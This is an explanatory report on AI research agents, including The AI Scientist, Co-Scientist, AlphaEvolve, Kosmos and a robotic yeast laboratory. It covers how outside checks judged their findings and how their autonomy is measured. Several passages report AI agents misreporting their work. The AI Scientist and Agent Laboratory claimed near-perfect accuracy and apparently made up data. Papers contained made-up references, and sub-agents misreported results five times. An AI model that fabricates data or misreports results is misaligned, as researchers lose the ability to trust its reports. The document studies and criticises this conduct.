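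AlphaEvolve can work on problems as different as geometry and faster code for fully homomorphic encryption (a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it), because people can write evaluators for both. It can't work out why some bacteria survive gentamicin, because that question doesn't meet Kohli's condition of a measurable goal. Unlike AlphaFold2, it doesn't need a large set of solved examples. It stops when it has found a high-scoring program, and people have to work out what the solution means and whether it is useful.

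### The AI Scientist: from an idea to a paper

The AI Scientist carries out nearly every step of a research project, but only in machine learning. Sakana AI built it with researchers at the universities of British Columbia and Oxford. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, which differ in how much people supply at the start.

In the template version, a person provides working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare's works. The system proposes variations on this experiment and writes a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan for each. It rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches a database of scientific papers, in up to ten rounds, and discards ideas too similar to published work.

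Once it has picked an idea, the system plans up to five experiments and changes the code to run them. If the code crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries to fix the problem, up to four times per experiment. After each experiment, the system writes notes on the results in a journal, which it uses to plan the next experiment and later to write the paper.

In the open-ended version, a person names a research area or a broad theme, and the system writes short proposals and then its own code from scratch. Sakana AI presents this version as a second stage of the project, after the template version had shown that the whole process could be automated.

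Without a template, the system has to find out whether an idea can work at all before it studies it in detail. It therefore divides the experiments into four stages:

1. It gets a basic version of the experiment to run.
2. It adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. It carries out the main experiments.
4. It removes or changes parts of the method to see which ones matter (researchers call this an ablation study).

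Within each stage, the system explores a tree in which each node is one attempt, with its own plan, code and results. If the code fails, or if a model that can read images finds a problem with the graphs, the system marks the node as buggy. It then chooses several nodes to develop in parallel, fixing any that are buggy and improving any that work. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from there.

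In one run, The AI Scientist studied "shortcuts" in image recognition. For example, a network that learns to read handwritten digits may rely on their colour if most of the sevens in its training data are red. It will then fail on a blue seven. The AI Scientist proposed slowing down learning in the parts of a network that pick up such shortcuts fastest. It made a set of coloured digits to test this, fixed a crash, added a dataset of celebrity faces, and balanced the combinations of colour and digit so that each had examples. Later it added pictures of birds and tested how much the details of the method mattered. Much of this is ordinary research work, and the system did it without a person deciding what to try next.

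The system then fills in a blank conference paper template section by section. It searches the literature for citations in up to 20 rounds and corrects errors that prevent the document from compiling. Finally, its Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. The first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), added finished ideas and their reviews to an archive and began again, so that in principle each project could build on earlier ones.

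The Automated Reviewer is more lenient than its overall accuracy suggests. On conference papers from 2025, which the language model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at another conference, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the two perform about equally well. But the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Unlike them, it rarely rejected a paper that deserved acceptance. This makes it too lenient for a system that has to filter out its own bad papers.

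When the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop for peer review, people had supplied the theme, chosen the most promising outputs at each stage, and checked that the code did what the paper claimed, although they didn't edit the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, but among many others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the three good ones.

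UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) reports that the AI Scientist can so far do research only in computer science, though its makers believe the method could work in other fields.

### The Chalmers yeast laboratory

Ross King, a computer scientist at Chalmers, has worked on robot scientists since before today's language models existed. His first was called Adam, and he designed the second, Eve, for drug discovery. His group has now combined Eve with language models and automated reasoning to study baker's yeast. The university announced the results on 30 September 2026, and Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*.

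The Chalmers system starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, written in a strict logical format, rather than asking a language model for hypotheses as Co-Scientist does. One fact might be that yeast without a certain gene grows poorly when lithium is present. A program searched these facts for frequent patterns, found 735, and wrote each one as a rule, or logic program.

The system then links the rules to measurements. An earlier study had measured the amino acids inside 4,678 strains of yeast, each lacking one gene. The system records which rules apply to each strain and uses a statistical model to find rules linked to unusually high or low levels of an amino acid. Each link is a hypothesis, and the system found 1,933 of them, covering 16 amino acids. One was that strains with poor resistance to lithium tend to contain little arginine. If a lack of arginine is part of the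 problem, adding arginine should help the yeast survive lithium, which an experiment can test.

The next steps use language models. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o explains the hypothesis and writes several versions of an experimental plan, and a second agent picks the best one. After a person has checked the plan for safety, a third agent translates it into a machine-readable format. The plan includes a negative control, an amino acid that shouldn't have the predicted effect. If it has the same effect, the result probably doesn't depend on the particular amino acid in the hypothesis.

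Robots then mix the solutions, grow the yeast for 20 hours and measure its growth throughout. They also prepare samples for a mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by their mass, so that the system can check whether the yeast took up the amino acid. Software analyses the results and stores them, including the failures, in a database that the system can search before it plans another experiment.

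### What the yeast experiments found

The robots first tested seven hypotheses about five amino acids: arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline. The system then tested one new hypothesis based on the results and checked another against data it already had. "Specific" in the table means that the compound in the hypothesis had an effect distinct from that of the negative control.

| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific? |
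|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate (new hypothesis) | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
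| Proline (existing data) | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect | No |

Experiments found a clear effect on resistance for six of the nine predictions, but the system had predicted the direction of the effect correctly for only three of those six, which is no better than chance. Nine cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the system is better at finding pairs of chemicals that interact than at explaining how they interact.

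The caffeine result is the strongest. Caffeine alone reduced the yeast's growth by 53.4%, and each additional millimole per litre of arginine reduced it by a further 19% beyond their separate effects. The mass spectrometer confirmed that arginine had built up in the cells. The control, alanine, also made caffeine more harmful, but less so. With spermine, adding glutamate had the predicted effect on growth, but the amount of glutamate inside the cells didn't clearly rise. Something the yeast makes from glutamate may be responsible, so the proposed explanation may be wrong.

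The system based its new hypothesis on an unexpected result from an earlier experiment, in which glutamate helped yeast resist formic acid. It searched chemical measurements from yeast under formic acid stress for other substances associated with better growth, and picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, by about 7% per unit. Brunnsåker and colleagues say this is the first demonstration of the effect. They also warn that aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast on their own, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret. The amount of aminoadipate in the cells also didn't rise as predicted.

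The system had predicted that proline would lower resistance to formic acid. But proline had already served as the control in the aminoadipate experiment and had shown no such effect, so the hypothesis could be given lower priority without using another day of robot time to test it.

People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes carried plates of yeast from one machine to another, and moved files between computers that weren't on the same network. Brunnsåker and colleagues think better robots and a different laboratory layout could remove most of this manual work. They claim that the only intellectual input people need to provide is setting the system's scope and limits.

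However, people made a large contribution by setting the scope, choosing yeast, the databases and the form of the hypotheses. Nearly all the hypotheses concern how an amino acid changes resistance to a stress. When the team tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. The statistical model also assumes that amino acid levels change in simple proportion, which isn't always true in cells. Wik (2026) quotes King in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* as saying that people remain essential for "defining research priorities, interpreting broader scientific significance and ensuring ethical oversight".

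### Where the feedback comes from

The four systems differ most in what tells them that an idea is wrong.

| System | What a person supplies | Main source of feedback | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | A research goal and constraints | A language model's judgement | A ranked list of hypotheses |
| AlphaEvolve | A problem, a first program and an evaluator | A program's score | A high-scoring program |
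| The AI Scientist | A research area, and starting code in one version | Computer experiments, with a language model judging the results | A paper and a review |
| Chalmers laboratory | Databases, the form of the hypotheses, chemicals and safety checks | Physical experiments on yeast | Test results and sometimes a new hypothesis |

A language model can assess almost any hypothesis, so Co-Scientist can work on cancer and antibiotic resistance without a new evaluator for each. But this assessment is the weakest of the four kinds of feedback because it adds no new observations. A program's score is much harder to game if the evaluator measures the right thing, but few scientific questions have such an evaluator.

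The AI Scientist gets strong feedback from its experiments, which can show that a method doesn't work regardless of how well the paper is written. It gets weaker feedback from a language model, which decides which results to pursue and whether the finished paper is any good. If the code doesn't implement the idea correctly, the experiment may measure the wrong thing, and the system may not detect the error.

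Experiments on yeast can contradict a hypothesis that every database and language model supports, as happened with lithium, but they are slow. The Chalmers system generated 1,933 hypotheses but ran new experiments on only eight, so its choice of what to test mattered a great deal, and that choice still came from a statistical model. Gottweis and colleagues would eventually like to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories. Experimental results, such as the death of bacteria, could then count against a hypothesis about gentamicin that had won every debate.

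## How good are the results when someone checks them?

People who check the work of AI research agents tend to find good ideas and competent computer experiments, but also conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Most of these checks are small, and the companies that built the systems took part in many of them. The most informative checks come from people who know the subject well, didn't build the system and have access to more than the finished paper.

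### Co-Scientist and antibiotic resistance

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can spread antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell to travel in, but to get into a new cell it needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each tail works only on certain bacteria, so it was hard to explain how cf-PICIs had spread across different species. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade on this question and concluded that cf-PICIs can use tails from many different phages.

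When Google asked Penadés to try Co-Scientist, he deliberately set it a question that his team had already explored, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. He hadn't yet published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Penadés emailed Google because he suspected someone had got into his computer, but the system hadn't seen his results.

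However, the team's earlier work pointed towards the answer, and Penadés himself has said that "everything was already published, but in different bits". Co-Scientist received the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails. When that paper was published, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it overlooked the restriction that the researchers had believed in.

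Putting those pieces together is still useful, since experts had taken years to do it. But this was a single question, and the person who chose it knew that it had a good answer and that most of the pieces were in the literature. A better test would use many questions and count how often the top-ranked hypothesis was false. When the list arrived, only the team's own experiments could show that the first explanation was better supported than the other four. The other four may still have been useful. *AI mirrors experimental science*, the team's paper on the test with Google, reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

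### Co-Scientist and liver scarring

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, compared Co-Scientist's suggestions with his own while looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that they asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might depend on epigenomic changes, which alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of protein to block, and Peltz picked two others after reading the literature.

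The team tested drugs against all five on tiny lumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They added one of the drugs along with a substance that causes scarring, and measured the fluorescence of the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars.

| Protein to block | Who suggested it | Drugs tested | Did they reduce scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
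| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

People often describe this as two successes out of three for Co-Scientist and none out of two for Peltz, which is correct if each protein counts as one suggestion. But the numbers are too small to show that Co-Scientist makes better suggestions. If exactly two of the five suggestions work, assigning three of the five to Co-Scientist at random would give it both of the good ones 30% of the time.

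Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) acknowledges that "a handful of papers" had already linked one of Co-Scientist's two successful picks to liver fibrosis, which suggests that the other had appeared in more. Co-Scientist seems to have found promising drugs that researchers had neglected, which is the purpose of searching for new uses of old drugs. Peltz, by contrast, had picked candidates that were prominent in the fibrosis literature.

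His picks might still work. Drugs that block EZH2 had reduced fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, so the results from either the mice or the lumps of tissue must be misleading about people. Three drugs that had reduced scarring in earlier experiments did so again, which is a good sign for the method. Still, Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for fibrosis have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients. The paper's most striking number, 91%, is how much vorinostat reduced certain changes in the way the cells package their DNA, not how much it reduced scarring.

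Google employees co-wrote both this study and the main Co-Scientist paper. In the main paper, Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the answers that Co-Scientist and three language models gave to 11 research questions, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5, so the experts preferred it only slightly.

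### Papers that passed peer review

The AI Scientist's developers tested its papers differently, by submitting them to reviewers who normally judge work by people. In 2025 they sent three to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and the workshop accepted one. The developers withdrew all three after the review, as agreed with the organisers.

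The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, so someone submitting three typical papers could have expected about two acceptances. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the magazine that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, called the papers "okay but not great". The papers contained made-up references, duplicated figures and weak methods. But the AI Scientist produced a passable paper in 15 hours for about $140, while Schneider thinks a student might need a semester for a first workshop paper.

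Autoscience's agent Carl appeared to do better, with three of its four submissions accepted. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had written them. But Undark reports that people contributed to the papers to varying degrees, so it isn't clear how much of the success was Carl's. Intology's agent Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of a leading language processing conference, which is harder to get into than a workshop. People also checked Zochi's results before submission and handled communication with the reviewers.

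*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons not to put much weight on such acceptances. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also have little time, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. Finally, agents can write papers so cheaply that a company could submit dozens and announce only the accepted ones.

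A finished paper can also have serious flaws that a reviewer who sees only the paper is unlikely to catch. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave a newer version of The AI Scientist data with deliberate errors, so that no honest method could score close to 100%. According to Undark, it sometimes reported 95% or even 100% accuracy. It and another agent, Agent Laboratory, also seem to have occasionally made up data while claiming to have used the original dataset.

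Passing peer review therefore shows that an agent can write a paper that a few busy reviewers find acceptable. That is an achievement, since earlier programs couldn't do it, but it is weak evidence that the results are true or important.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues, who include researchers at Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, designed a stricter test called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the people who wrote the paper to grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months thinking about the same question.

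They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from what the model has seen before. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and additional computing power for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the research.

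The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the paper on tables got 1. Both papers were also longer than NeurIPS allows, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

The agents did the engineering well. They fixed broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that could reproduce every result. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of errors. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled their own early ideas.

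The problems began when experiments went badly. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. Although it had 110 hours left to design better tests, it decided that no method of this kind could work and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of six methods doesn't show that a seventh would fail. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

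More criticism didn't solve the problem. The agents could ask another AI agent to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started over with a better design. Both agents finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

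However, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Sub-agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. This is much better than what Shah's team found in the older systems, although the tests were different.

These results call for caution because two papers are a very small sample and the agents had to hand in a paper even if they had failed. The graders were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence, and they list this as a possible bias. But the AI reviewer had no stake in the original papers and still made similar criticisms, so the graders' preferences probably don't explain the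 rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the test on tables with a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. This agent used real data with a real shift, which was an improvement, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and contributed nothing new. The failures could still be temporary, because early trials of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had gone much worse than the main runs, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

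The test also measured how well agents work alone. In defining a research intern, OpenAI assumes that a person directs the work. A supervisor who checked the work after the first day might have told the agent to run a larger experiment. The agents' engineering skill could be valuable to a researcher who makes those decisions.

### The accuracy of Kosmos's reports

Edison Scientific's agent Kosmos analyses data that scientists have already collected. A scientist provides a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours running many sub-agents that write code or search the literature. It then writes a few reports in which every statement cites a paper or code. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company checked these reports.

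The team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to verify them by searching the literature or doing their own analysis. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, which made it harder for them to repeat its mistakes. They found 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
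|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The interpretations matter most because they contain the supposed discovery, and only slightly more than half of them held up. Only 19 were checked, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Edison also organised the check and chose the reports, so it isn't an independent audit, but it is still useful because the result is unfavourable to the company. Across the three reports, 21 statements in total were wrong, an average of seven per report.

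Kosmos misinterpreted some of the data in one of its successes. It received measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion in work they hadn't yet published. But Kosmos also claimed to have ruled out that the brains were making new building blocks from scratch. The data couldn't settle this, because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues point out this mistake themselves.

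Kosmos's developers also say that one run does about six months of work, based on estimates from seven groups that used it. Their own calculation gives 4.1 months. It assumes that a scientist would need 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each analysis. Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers per run, so reading accounts for more than half of the 4.1 months. A scientist who knows the field wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so the calculation is a poor measure of how much time Kosmos saves.

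### What outsiders can check

Independent checks are only possible if developers publish enough information. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined the public record of 24 systems, most of them for AI research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the logs of their runs or the random seeds, which are numbers used to repeat a run exactly. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether their results were new.

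The survey also graded each system's autonomy, meaning how much of the research it decides without a person. Nine systems qualified as closed loops, but seven of them only re-ran steps mechanically, and for another, only the developers vouched for the results. The one closed loop with outside validation was CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that didn't use a language model. On this evidence, readers can infer very little from a system's high autonomy about whether its results are correct.

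The survey's numbers are rough, because two people who graded the same systems agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about which files were public. The survey also focuses on AI research, so it provides little evidence about laboratories like the one at Chalmers, where experiments on yeast provide an outside check. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more positive about biology, where laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems. But they write that the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal" there too.

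An earlier dispute over GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for predicting stable materials, shows why checks on novelty matter. Researchers had made some materials with GNoME's help, and people described them as new. In 2024 Robert Palgrave of University College London analysed them and concluded that none was new, according to a brief mention in *Google’s latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (Griffin, 2025). If Palgrave is right, the materials are not discoveries, but they could still be evidence that GNoME predicts stability well, since any material that has already been made must be stable enough to exist.

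It can be hard to tell what a laboratory has made. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose team reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how the compounds were identified. Even when a robot carries out every step correctly, the reported result can be wrong if the software misreads the final measurement.

### Do agents lack laboratory experience?

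Some critics think these weaknesses come from the way developers build agents. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn from published papers, which leave out much of what scientists know. Papers rarely explain the practical skills scientists learn at the bench, such as noticing that a curve has the wrong shape or that a result looks too clean. They also rarely report failures. If several groups had tried a battery material and abandoned it without publishing, an agent that had read every paper on batteries could still recommend it.

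Bisht and colleagues say that more papers won't fix this, because new ones will have the same gaps. They say a better scaffold won't either, since an agent can't look up something nobody wrote down. They accept that agents already work well as assistants, and they exempt mathematics from their argument, where a computer can quickly check a proof.

Some evidence supports the claim that the missing records of failure matter. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then chose better conditions for making new ones than experienced chemists did. Laboratories could fill the gap by writing down their failures and giving them to agents, as the Chalmers system already does with its own experiments. In *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind similarly proposes giving agents old laboratory notebooks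 and short instruction files that describe how a scientist works.

The Co-Scientist tests fit the objection only partly. Co-Scientist did well at combining published facts, and people did the laboratory work, so both tests are consistent with the view that agents are good assistants. But experience didn't help the people much in either case. Penadés's team was wrong about where the tails came from, and Peltz's decades of expertise led him to two drugs that failed. Knowing a field well can make a scientist too confident about what won't work, which may give an outsider, human or AI, an advantage.

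Kirgis and colleagues' results are harder to explain by a lack of bench skills, because their agents worked entirely on computers and handled the practical side well. A lack of failure records may explain the results better. A published paper usually presents the approach that worked and leaves out the weeks in which the researchers doubted it, ran a bigger test or started again. An agent that has learned from such papers might not do these things when it should. However, Bisht and colleagues worry that language models will fail to abandon hypotheses when they should, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned them too quickly because they misjudged how much evidence it takes to reject an idea.

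Kosmos made a similar mistake about the mouse brains when it answered a question with data that couldn't settle it. But textbooks explain the difference between how much of a chemical is present and how fast a cell makes it, and Kosmos had access to the literature. It probably lacked judgement rather than information, and it is less clear that laboratory notebooks would supply that.

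## Who chooses the questions?

People still choose nearly all the questions that AI research agents work on. Agents now make more of the later choices, such as which experiment to run next, and their suggestions can influence what people decide to study. An agent can greatly affect a research agenda (which questions to study, in what order and with what resources) even if nobody has given it the power to set one.

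### Six levels of autonomy

Ross King, whose group built the Chalmers yeast laboratory, proposes six levels for how much of a research project a system decides without human intervention (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Everything else, from the question to the conclusion |
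| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one limited task, such as analysing data or optimising a specified function | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model | Set the question, the available actions and the limits |
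| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Comes up with smaller questions within a broad field, investigates them and reports its conclusions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

Only level 5 includes deciding which problems are important. King writes that today's systems rarely do this, and that people are still better at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

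The levels don't measure quality. King points out that a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A very capable system might also have a low level because people supervise it closely for safety or legal reasons. He wants developers to report reliability, scientific importance and risk separately.

The scale does favour the kind of system King builds. A robot that tests simple hypotheses about yeast ranks above Co-Scientist, which can suggest drugs for leukaemia but needs people to test them.

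### Four questions instead of one number

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of systems that run physical experiments, describe autonomy with four questions instead:

1. Who chooses the scientific objective?
2. Who chooses the next experiment or measurement?
3. Who carries it out and deals with anything that goes wrong?
4. Who decides whether the evidence supports the claim?

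A system can have a lot of autonomy on one question and none on another. In one laboratory, a program might choose each new recipe for a material while a person mixes the ingredients. In another, a robot might do the mixing while a person chooses the recipes. Scoring autonomy with a single number would mean ranking one laboratory above the other, although they have automated different jobs.

Xu and colleagues also count the human work before and after an experiment, such as building the equipment and confirming the results. A laboratory that reports only how long its robots ran unattended can make its research look more autonomous than it was.

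The table applies both methods to five systems. The levels are interpretations of King's definitions, and some are debatable.

| System | Level | Objective | Next experiment | Carrying it out | Judging the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 1 | People | People | AlphaFold2 makes the prediction, and people do any laboratory work | People, with a confidence score to help |
| AlphaEvolve | 1 or 3 | The user | AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | A scoring program that the user wrote |
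| Co-Scientist | 2 | The scientist | Co-Scientist ranks the options, and people choose | People | People |
| The AI Scientist | 2 to 4 | A person names the field, and the system picks the question | The AI Scientist | The AI Scientist | A language model, then people |
| Chalmers laboratory | 3 | King's group | The system, within a fixed form of hypothesis | Robots, with some help from people | Software, with people judging the wider significance |

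AlphaEvolve is hard to place among King's levels. It optimises a specified function, which King gives as an example of level 1, but it also tests programs, scores them and uses the scores to decide what to try next. This is a closed loop if running a program counts as an experiment.

The AI Scientist is even harder to place. Its open-ended version can start from a broad field, choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper, which fits level 4. But for the workshop papers, people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, which is closer to level 2. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with its own scale from L0 to L4, doesn't rate a system higher just for performing more steps. It puts both The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist at L2 because people still have to check whether their results are valid.

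A single level also doesn't show how a system's errors are detected. The AI Scientist can get a higher level than the Chalmers laboratory, but its own reviewer is a lenient language model, whereas the Chalmers system tests its predictions by growing yeast. Somebody who saw only the levels might trust The AI Scientist more, even though its results are checked less rigorously.

Even laboratories at the same level can differ in this way. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that looked for the best oxidant for a reaction and the best amount to use. Researchers approved the limits of the project, and the agent chose measurements within them. It could not change the limits or control the instrument directly. It ranked the oxidants itself, but a separate analysis of the measurements produced the same ranking, so nobody had to rely on the agent's judgement alone.

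*Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) describes a microscope system that studied how tiny regions of a material switch their electrical polarisation. In the area it could see, a region's polarisation and its distance from a boundary were too closely linked for the system to tell which one mattered, so it stopped and reported what it could not resolve. Both systems chose their own measurements within a question that people had set, so both could reasonably count as level 3. But the microscope system also recognised when more measurements of the same kind wouldn't help, which King's scale doesn't take into account.

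People chose the objective, or at least the field, in all of these cases. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, reports the same pattern in three well-known successes, including Co-Scientist's drug candidates. In each, people selected the problem and carried out the physical experiments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

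OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Each company measured itself, and the two measured different things.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It calculated this by dividing the agents' total running time into eight-hour days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including sub-agents and agents that run at the same time.

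This doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people. Suppose the microbiologist asks four agents to search for papers on gentamicin for six hours each. Together they have worked for 24 hours, or three agent-workdays, even if she uses only one paragraph of what they find. The figure does show how quickly OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents, since total agent time was below total human time before June. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to publicise the figure, and repeated it in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business.

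*Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) suggests counting decisions instead of actions. A fixed script can take thousands of measurements without making a new high-level decision, while one decision can redirect a whole project. The paper proposes recording each important decision with the goal, evidence and measure of success behind it. A laboratory that kept such records could count how many times an agent changed the direction of its research.

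OpenAI's closest measure of who chooses the questions is the share of its coding agents' output that goes to planning. It sorted the text the agents produced into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, using a classification from the research organisation Epoch AI. High-level planning was "a minimal fraction" of the output. This suggests that researchers mostly use agents to carry out work, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because an agent can write 10,000 lines of code to test an idea and then recommend abandoning the idea in one sentence.

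In another of OpenAI's measurements, its coding agents needed human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An intervention could be a small correction or a new plan, so this figure is better evidence that agents need help than of who makes the important decisions.

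Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined Slack messages and other internal records, then graded the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was graded AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, or higher.

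"Leads" is misleading here, because a person who gives Claude a high-level prompt has already decided what it should work on. Only at AL5 would the AI identify the problem itself, and Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached that level. The 26% therefore measures how much freedom Claude has once it has a task, and Claude's share of the decisions about what to research could be much smaller.

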